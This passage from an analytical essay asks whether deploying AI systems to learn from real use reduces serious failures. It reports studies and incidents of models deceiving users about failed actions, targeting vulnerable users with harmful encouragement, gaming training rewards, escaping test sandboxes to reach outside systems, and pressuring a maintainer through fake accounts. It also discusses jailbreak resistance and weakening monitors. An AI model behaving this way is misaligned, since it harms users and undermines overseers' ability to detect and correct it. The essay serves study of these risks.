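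Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions. People seldom put a heart on a refusal, so the reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals. Han and colleagues found that filtering such examples out of the data barely helped, and they relied on the separate safety reward to limit the damage. They conclude that careful weighting can largely maintain safety and helpfulness. That is a reasonable reading of the version with the smaller weight, but it means that the other rewards were counteracting the effect of training on hearts. The safety scores came from another reward model, so they don't show whether users came to more harm.

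### When few users are easily influenced

Meta's models trained on heart reactions were equally cheerful with everyone. It would be worse if a model learned which users it could win over by harmful means and behaved well with everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, because an experiment on real people would have been unethical.

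The researchers began with small chat models that already had safety training, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Other language models simulated the users and rated the answers. The researchers then trained the chat models towards the highly rated conversations and away from the poorly rated ones, and repeated the process.

In one setting, the chat model acted as a therapist for simulated users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. When every user rewarded encouragement to give in, the model learned within a few rounds to provide it. In another, the model tried to book a flight with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see, and it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

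The researchers then made only some of the therapy users easy to influence. Those users rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were easy to influence, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged only them. It could advise a former addict who seemed independent to stay clean, but encourage one who seemed gullible to use again. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would find mostly good advice.

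The researchers mixed standard safety examples into every round, but this helped surprisingly little. The harmful behaviour remained common even when the examples made up 75 per cent of the training data. They did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was. This is probably because a model can meet both training goals by behaving well in the situations the safety examples cover and badly with the users who reward bad behaviour.

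Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but it backfired in the booking task. The chat model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk people out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to detect.

Williams and colleagues made the problem easier to produce than it would be in a real product. The profiles of easily influenced users contained hints that these users were gullible, although the targeting also appeared without these hints. Simulated users may also reward bad advice more consistently than real ones. The results held for Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small. These findings show that ratings can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often it happens in commercial models.

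### How users rate conversations that may harm them

This kind of training is dangerous only if real people approve of answers that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that they often do. The team, led from Anthropic, which makes Claude, used software to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 without reading them individually. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to distort a user's view of reality, replace their moral judgment, or take over their personal decisions.

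About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The severe forms of the other two problems were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. If conversations are a fair guide to users, about one user in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

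Most of the risk was outside ordinary work. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

These figures measure potential harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of actions that didn't reflect the user's own values in 0.018 per cent. Both are probably underestimates, since few people return to tell a chatbot that its advice went badly. The classifier is also imprecise. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

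Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June. A shift towards riskier subjects doesn't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those subjects. The rise began around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, and the researchers don't attribute it to any model.

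Part of the rise could come from changes in who leaves ratings. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying, and a better model then eliminates 400 of the others, which were complaints about simple errors. The worrying share rises from 2 to 3.3 per cent, although there are still only 20 worrying conversations. Users may also have grown more willing to discuss personal problems. The trend therefore isn't evidence that training on ratings made Claude worse, or that a year of use made this problem rarer.

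The ratings are the most important finding for the deploy-to-learn claim. For all three problems, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. But users gave below-average ratings when they had sent a message the model wrote for them and regretted it. Ratings can expose harm that users recognise, but someone who still believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to give a low rating.

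Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 answers to each, and let the reward model choose the best. Giving it more answers to choose from barely changed how often it chose a disempowering one. This is better than raw thumbs-up data would suggest, but it means more training with this reward model probably wouldn't fix the problem.

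### Selection as an unstated reward

A company can train on users' preferences without collecting ratings. People post the AI answers they like and discard the rest, and developers later train new models on text from the web. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proved in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that repeatedly training on answers selected this way is a form of reinforcement learning.

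The proof uses REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. For each answer it tries, REINFORCE adjusts the model by R × ∇log π(y|x), which is the reward R multiplied by the change that would make the answer more likely. If R is 1 for every answer people keep and 0 for every answer they discard, only the kept answers change the model, as in ordinary training on those answers. If people keep 200 answers out of 1,000, both methods push the model in the same direction, but the REINFORCE step is one-fifth as large. Answers from older models can be handled the same way by weighting them differently.

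Nobody has to choose this reward or write it down. It might favour correct code, but it might also favour funny screenshots or confident medical advice, and it could work against the developer's safety training. Training also doesn't penalise discarded answers, so dangerous answers become rarer only because the kept answers become more likely.

Corrêa and colleagues showed how powerful selection can be. They had a small model solve planning puzzles, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, trained the next generation only on its correct solutions, and repeated this five times. The number of block puzzles the model solved out of 1,000 rose from 52 to 154. Without selection, it rose only to 79, even though the model trained on 4,017 solutions instead of 356.

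A computer program could check each of those solutions exactly. The experiment is good evidence that selection improves a skill when the selector can recognise success. It didn't involve real users or measure safety, and people who share an answer can't check it nearly as well as the program could.

### What user feedback improves

User feedback works best when people can quickly see whether they got what they wanted. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer either accepts or ignores. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they trained Tab on those choices. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so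 the model learns to show a suggestion only when that chance is above 25 per cent.

The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw far fewer unwanted ones. This clear improvement relied on millions of judgments that contractors could hardly have supplied. But a programmer can accept code with an unnoticed security hole, and the model would still be rewarded for it.

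Training on conversations also has benefits. Jin and colleagues asked a model to rewrite answers that users had complained about, and trained it to prefer the rewrites. It became better at following instructions and adapting to individual users, provided the researchers filtered out poor data. Its average score on reasoning tests also rose, from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent, but in that part of the study simulated users pointed out the mistakes. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a related method, which shows a model the user's next message, observes how the model would then change its answer, and trains it to answer that way from the start. The paper reports that the model improved on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without losing other abilities.

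Such gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on users' complaints raised scores on one conversation test but not on a harder one. None of these studies measured serious failures.

Cursor has since applied live training to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In A/B tests, 2.3 per cent more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and users sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

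Composer also found ways to cheat. Cursor originally left failed commands out of the training data, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems and argues that real users make cheating hard to hide, so each attempt serves as a bug report. That is persuasive for cheating that disrupts people's work. Staff caught the second problem because the model was making far fewer edits overall. But harm to 2 per cent of users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, might hardly change an overall figure like that.

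Frequent updates also make earlier safety test results less reliable. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns continuously from its users. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to give in, and its original test results no longer apply. This scenario depends on a bias against refusals in user feedback, which both Meta's hearts and the complaints in WildChat contained. Cursor reruns its tests before each release, but they would catch such a change only if they include requests that the model should refuse.

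## Has watching real use reduced serious failures in chat models and agents?

Developers can learn from conversations without rewarding a model for the answers users liked. Staff search the deployment data for dangerous answers, decide what the model should have done, and train and test it on those cases. A clinician, for example, can give a low rating to a warm, agreeable answer that the user would have rated highly.

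### Suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most detailed account of this approach. OpenAI wrote guides to good and bad answers for conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It checked the guides with outside experts, retrained GPT-5 (ChatGPT's default model), and released the new version on 3 October. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal answers or rating the model's.

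| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in bad answers in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in bad answers to hard cases as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, August → October | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

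Zeff (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* that, because ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, the suicide figure means over a million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal.

Such estimates are prone to error because the conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that about one message in 10,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of those messages and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. In a million messages, it would find 90 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Unless staff remove the false alarms, a measured improvement in answers to flagged messages would mostly reflect answers to people who were not in crisis.

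The measures of improvement are also inconsistent. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already reported that August's GPT-5 gave over 25 per cent fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the October version then cut the remaining poor answers by 65 per cent, it should have given about 74 per cent fewer than GPT-4o (1 − 0.75 × 0.35). Clinicians found only 39 per cent fewer. They were judging unusually hard cases, and they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which would make any difference between two models harder to measure.

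The automated scores rose most, but they are the weakest evidence. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), staff built these tests around cases that existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail on 10 per cent of hard prompts, but on different ones. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would score zero and the new one 100 per cent, although neither is safer. This problem affects the comparisons in real use and by clinicians less, and both show fewer failures. The update therefore probably did improve the answers, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

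However, GPT-5, the August model, did worse than GPT-4o in one outside test. The Center for Countering Digital Hate gave both models the same 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and similar subjects, and judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's. The difference could be due to chance. The group also used the developer interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and OpenAI objected that the results didn't reflect its October changes.

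OpenAI did this work under legal pressure. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. If the allegation is true, OpenAI had detected the danger but did not act on it, so more deployment data would not have helped.

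OpenAI acknowledged around the same time that its safeguards could fall short in long conversations. By October, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. If each had a 5 per cent chance of failure, someone who had 20 such conversations would still have a 64 per cent chance of at least one failure.

OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's content restrictions in February 2025 and tightened them sharply after the lawsuit, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*. In October, Altman said the tighter rules had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems, and announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations. As with YouTube and Meta, a company can know how to prevent a harm and still decide that the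 drawbacks of doing so outweigh the benefits.

### Bad answers and harmed people

Even a reliable 65 per cent fall in bad answers could leave the number of people harmed unchanged. OpenAI counted answers that did "not fully comply" with its guides, and did not break its figures down by severity. Such answers could include both failing to suggest a crisis line and encouraging a suicide. If 5 of every 100 bad answers are of the most serious kind, a developer can eliminate 65 without eliminating any of those 5.

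It also didn't publish the rate of bad answers in real use, only the percentage by which the rate fell. Without the rate, nobody outside the company can calculate how many people still get a bad answer each week. That number could grow even as the rate falls, because use is growing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, surveyed 2,028 people and found that 33 per cent had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily (*Frontier AI Trends Report*).

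Counting deaths would not show whether the update helped either. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect. Suppose ChatGPT contributed to 100 more deaths, and the update prevented 65 of them. The total would fall by less than 0.1 per cent, well within ordinary yearly variation.

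A randomized trial would be more informative. OpenAI already runs A/B tests, so it could release a safety update to a random half of its users first, then ask both halves how they are sleeping, how their relationships are going and whether they have sought help. This would still miss the rarest harms, but it would measure the update's effects on people rather than on the model's answers. Comparing one year's published figures with the next is a poor substitute, since OpenAI warns that its methods keep changing and later measurements may not be comparable.

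### Attackers who adapt

People who misuse a model cause its failures deliberately. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add monitors to block those the model fails to refuse, and attackers look for ways around both. The most useful thing an attacker can find is a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a whole category of harmful requests.

The UK AI Security Institute measures the strength of a model's safeguards by how long its experts need to find a way past them. It compared two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse. The first took 10 minutes because a publicly known method worked, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute has still broken the safeguards of every system it has tested.

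The institute attributes this improvement partly to companies' efforts to find and quickly close universal jailbreaks, and also to new training methods and real-time monitoring. But hired experts found many of the weaknesses that companies fixed. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes how the institute's team searched for attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, reported what it found and helped fix it. The published figures don't show how much the companies learned from real attackers.

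The gains are also narrow. Davies reports that one model resisted for about five hours on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some resisted for about 30 minutes and others for about five hours. More capable models were barely more resistant. In a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies concludes that resistance comes mainly from deliberate investment.

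In 2026, experts could still break the best safeguards within hours or days. The institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours that April, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. It also broke the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer agent tasks. These times aren't strictly comparable with the 2025 figure, because the requests and the attackers' tools differed. If attackers with better tools took about as long, that could mean the defences had improved.

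Attackers can adapt to new defenses, unlike road hazards such as potholes, which don't become harder to see when a car learns to avoid them. Davies says that every time defenders have made progress, his team has built more sophisticated attacks, and he expects other determined attackers to do the same.

An attacker also needs only one weakness. If a model has 100 weaknesses and an expert would need 700 hours on average to find any particular one, the expert would find the first in about 7 hours. Repairing half of them would raise that to about 14 hours. Removing half of a set of equally common road hazards would halve the crashes they cause, but an attacker who has found one working method can reuse and share it, so the number of dangerous answers might not fall at all. The repairs still help, because some attackers will give up before 14 hours.

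Attackers deliberately search for rare weaknesses, so a developer who catches them can discover faults that ordinary use might not expose for years. But the most skilled attackers are the most likely to avoid detection.

An attacker who fails against one model can move to another. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models and estimated what a low-effort attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000 for each model.

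FAR.AI adds that every weakness it found belonged to a known class, for which other companies already used a defence. Some companies had therefore not applied what others had learned. Fable 5's results also show the limits of learning from known attacks. It withstood FAR.AI's automatic combinations of familiar techniques, but experts who could devise new ones defeated it within hours.

Stronger safeguards can inconvenience ordinary users. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards cautious, knowing they would sometimes block harmless requests. It has also drafted a scale for jailbreak severity, which could help distinguish minor lapses from those that substantially help an attacker. Hours and dollars measure how hard misuse is, but not how much of it happens.

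### OpenAI's long-running model

Agents leave a fuller record than chatbots, because developers can see what the model did as well as what it wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI reported on a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which it had released only to a limited group of its staff. In use, the model sometimes got round restrictions to finish a task, where earlier models had usually given up. OpenAI's tests had missed these failures, partly because the tests were suited to shorter tasks.

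OpenAI suspended access and turned the incidents into new tests. Engineers also found that the model retained its instructions less well as a task went on, so they trained it to retain them for longer. They added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because a sequence can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. They also gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

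To test the monitoring, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

This follows almost every step of the learning loop in the medicines example, and few developers have published one so complete. But the final check was weak. OpenAI didn't say how many cases it replayed. If it replayed 20 and the safeguards caught every serious action, they could still miss up to 14 per cent of serious actions, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Those cases had also shaped the safeguards, so success on them is poor evidence that the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure.

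There was also no control group. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doesn't behave the same way every time, so some replays might have gone well without any new safeguards. Running each case many times, with and without the safeguards, would have shown their effect. Because OpenAI changed the model's training, the monitoring and the users' controls together, nobody can tell from the clean weeks which change mattered. It would help to know, because either the monitor or the training can fail on the next model while the other still works.

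### The pauses of August and September

The next serious failure happened outside the setting OpenAI had just fixed. That same July, models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did so despite existing controls, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had focused on internal use and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

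OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended the monitoring. It now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they should stop the run. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as what it monitors.

On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it 3 minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch then failed. OpenAI blocked the route at two separate layers, abandoned that training run and paused work on its most capable models until 1 October. According to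 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The September incident was less severe than July's, and OpenAI caught it quickly, so the company had apparently become better at noticing escapes, but it still failed to prevent this one. The training already penalised this kind of behaviour, which suggests that the penalty alone was not enough. Calling this a failed repair in the same sense as Waymo's would be unfair, because OpenAI had said in August that its security work was still under way. Two incidents also can't establish a trend without the number of training runs, which OpenAI hasn't published.

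### Do fixes carry over to the next model?

A developer can reuse the tests, training examples and monitors it built for one model, but it has to produce the safe behaviour again in the next. OpenAI partly addressed this in October 2025 by adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. Those tests will catch a known fault if it returns in a similar form.

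The record for agents is mixed. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because OpenAI had to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence was also the problem with the long-running model. The same fault, or a similar one, seems to have returned in a later model, but this time OpenAI found it before release. The UK AI Security Institute also found that GPT-6 Astra, another recent model, still took unsanctioned actions in simulations.

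Monitors may carry over less well than tests. Many read the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what the model is trying to do. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, so a good test result may not predict how they behave in use.

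Lessons can also be slow to pass between organisations. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring, which are much the same fixes as OpenAI's.

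### What incident databases can show

Public databases of AI incidents are an uncertain guide to the trend across all developers. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies largely on news reports. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in it for 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. But ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled, from about 100 million in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024. If use of all AI had grown that fast, incidents per user would have fallen by nearly half.

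Neither figure reliably measures safety. The number of entries depends on how much people use AI, how often it fails and what share of failures people report. Reporting is voluntary, and that share can change when journalists take an interest in a subject or a lawsuit prompts families to look through old conversations. Newspapers also tend to cover the first case of its kind and ignore later ones, so these databases are better at revealing new types of failure than at showing whether old ones have stopped.

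Incident databases that rely on victims' reports can miss incidents that the victims don't notice. In July and August 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real systems outside the test. 北京商报 reported that two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

Anthropic's review also measured how often failures occurred, which the databases can't do because they lack a known number of runs. It found three incidents in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. Developers could search records of customers' use in the same way and publish the result each year, although it would still take time to tell whether rare failures were becoming less common. Even if Anthropic's next 141,000 runs contained no incidents, the rate might not have changed, since three incidents spread randomly across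 two equal batches have a one-in-eight chance of all falling in the first.

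## Could the failures have been found without releasing the system?

Developers have learned a good deal from real use, but that justifies a release only if they couldn't have learned the same things at less risk. The failures fall into three groups, according to what the developer knew or could easily have found out beforehand. Almost any failure looks predictable afterwards, so one should count as foreseeable only if a rule or a well-known fact had already described the danger.

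| | Vehicles | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable from known rules | Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses | ChatGPT gave poor answers to suicidal users |
| Found by testing but overruled, or missed by it | Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after the June 2026 repair | GPT-4o flattered its users |
| Revealed only by real use | Two Waymos hit the same towed truck | GPT-5.1 passed off calculations as web searches |

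The law on school buses is in every American driver's handbook, so Waymo could have tested every update against stopped buses, even though it could hardly have predicted that its August 2025 update would cause violations. Similarly, OpenAI's service had hundreds of millions of users, so it was certain to hear from suicidal people, and clinicians already had guidance on how to answer them. It is less clear that OpenAI could have found its failures before release, because it did test answers to suicidal users, and one acknowledged weakness was in long conversations.

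Waymo already knew about the construction-zone fault when it released the June 2026 repair, so whatever tests supported that repair missed something. Expert testers felt that something was off with GPT-4o before the launch, but OpenAI gave more weight to users' ratings.

The truck that two Waymos hit in 2023 was facing backwards and at an angle behind the tow truck, a position that no traffic rule describes. The chat example comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers call this "calculator hacking", and OpenAI wasn't tracking it when it released the model.

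Only the two failures in the bottom row can support the deploy-to-learn claim, and both are imperfect examples. A Waymo with a safety driver could have met the same truck, and the driver could have braked. OpenAI's researchers found that they could have caught calculator hacking before the release by testing GPT-5.1 on old conversations.

### Simulated roads

The simplest driving simulator replays a recorded drive. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, so if the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the car behind may drive straight through it. In closed-loop simulation, the other road users react to the simulated car. Waymo considers this essential for studying rare events, such as a car cutting across three lanes of a freeway, and says nobody could find every unusual case by driving.

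A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that simulators have traditionally been limited by the road data a company has collected. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a "world model" meant to overcome this limit. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a huge variety of videos and generates interactive scenes. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce what its cars' cameras and lidar would record. Engineers can use text prompts to add snow or an elephant, rearrange the traffic in a recorded drive, or convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation.

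Waymo hasn't published figures on how well the world model predicts real failures, and one coincidence is a reason for caution. The February demonstrations included a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it. About ten weeks later, a Waymo on a real road slowed down for floodwater and then drove into it. This doesn't show that the simulator was wrong, because Waymo may never have used the demonstration as a test. But a simulator can reveal this kind of fault only if someone runs the right scene, the simulated water produces the sensor readings that real water would, and the scoring counts driving slowly into it as a failure.

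Waymo could run a fairer test by publishing its simulations' predicted rates of crashes and traffic violations before launching in a new city, then comparing them with the actual rates a year later.

The world model depends less on deployment than older simulators do, because much of its knowledge comes from other people's videos. Adapting it to Waymo's sensors presumably still took driving logs, but safety drivers can collect those.

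### Expert attackers

Red-teaming means having skilled people try to make a system fail before the public can. It has predicted very well whether a determined attacker could succeed, since the UK AI Security Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. It needs no deployment data, although testers often borrow tricks that real attackers have used.

Red-teaming is much worse at predicting how often something will go wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI has a related test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the true rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The test correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, about as often as random guessing would.

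Testing can also do harm. AISI (2026) reports that in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm followed, but a developer who tests dangerous abilities instead of releasing a model still has to isolate the test from the outside world.

### Replaying old conversations

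Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested new models on what people had asked an older one. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next answer. An automated audit looked for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and another model then counted the known kinds to forecast how often they would occur after release. Once the new model was released, the researchers ran the same count on its real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

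The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The table shows four kinds of disallowed content that became more common when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5. The researchers made these particular forecasts retrospectively.

| Per 100,000 answers | GPT-5, observed | GPT-5.1, forecast | GPT-5.1, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
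| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 4.6 | 9.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 20.2 | 38.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 38.6 | 70.4 |

The forecasts were right that all four would rise, but the true rates were 1.5 to 2 times as high as forecast. Across all the larger changes for which both methods gave a prediction, replaying conversations got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the hard prompts.

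These figures also bear on whether each release is safer than the last. All four kinds of content were at least twice as common in the newer model, after three more months of use. These four aren't a fair sample, since other kinds may have become rarer. Rates also depend on what people ask, and the researchers found that misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next.

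For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes, although they revised them after the release. The replay was closer in only 11 of 20 categories than a simple guess that nothing would change, and it was no better overall on the main statistical measure. It did better on larger changes, coming closer than the simple guess in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

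The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors arose because the replay didn't run the model under quite the same conditions as the real service. The researchers estimate that if the conditions had matched, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

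Very rare failures are harder to find. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The GPT-5.4 study counted misbehaviour in about 700,000 real answers and assumed that its audit would detect any new type that occurred at least ten times. On that assumption, the study could reliably rule out only new types more common than about one in 35,000 answers. In a service that gives 100 million answers a day, a type just below that rate would occur nearly 3,000 times a day.

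The method also requires an earlier deployment, because the old conversations had to come from one. Outsiders can use the public WildChat conversations instead, but these date from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI notes that people who volunteer to share their chats may avoid sensitive subjects. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64 per cent of the time about which of two models would do better.

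### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Even a sample with no failures contains some information about rare failures. A model that nearly always refuses a dangerous request may comply once in 10,000 attempts, and a developer can estimate the chance of compliance for each prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest chance in a sample of prompts grows predictably as the sample gets larger.

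Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten has divided the exponent by 1.5, from 6 to 4. If that continues, the exponent will be 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, a chance of about 1 in 460, and 1.78 for the worst of 100,000, about 1 in 60. The developer would therefore expect 100,000 prompts to include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, even though they might not have seen a single harmful answer in testing.

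Jones and colleagues give each prompt with a chance p a score of −ln(−ln p). For the highest scores, the score plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts is roughly a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

They tested this mainly on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the right answer in 86 per cent of cases. Over a wider range of sample sizes, their forecasts of the worst prompt's chance of causing a failure were that close 72 per cent of the time. About a third of those forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error. In a release decision, a tenfold error can be the difference between expecting one serious failure a month and one every three days.

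The "deployments" in these tests were large sets of prompts that another model had written, at most 1,000 times the size of the sample, so the study didn't forecast failures among real users. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future prompts would resemble the sampled ones. To make that realistic, they suggest sampling from past usage or a small beta test, which would again rely on deployment data. The assumption would fail if attackers changed their approach or customers found a new use for the model.

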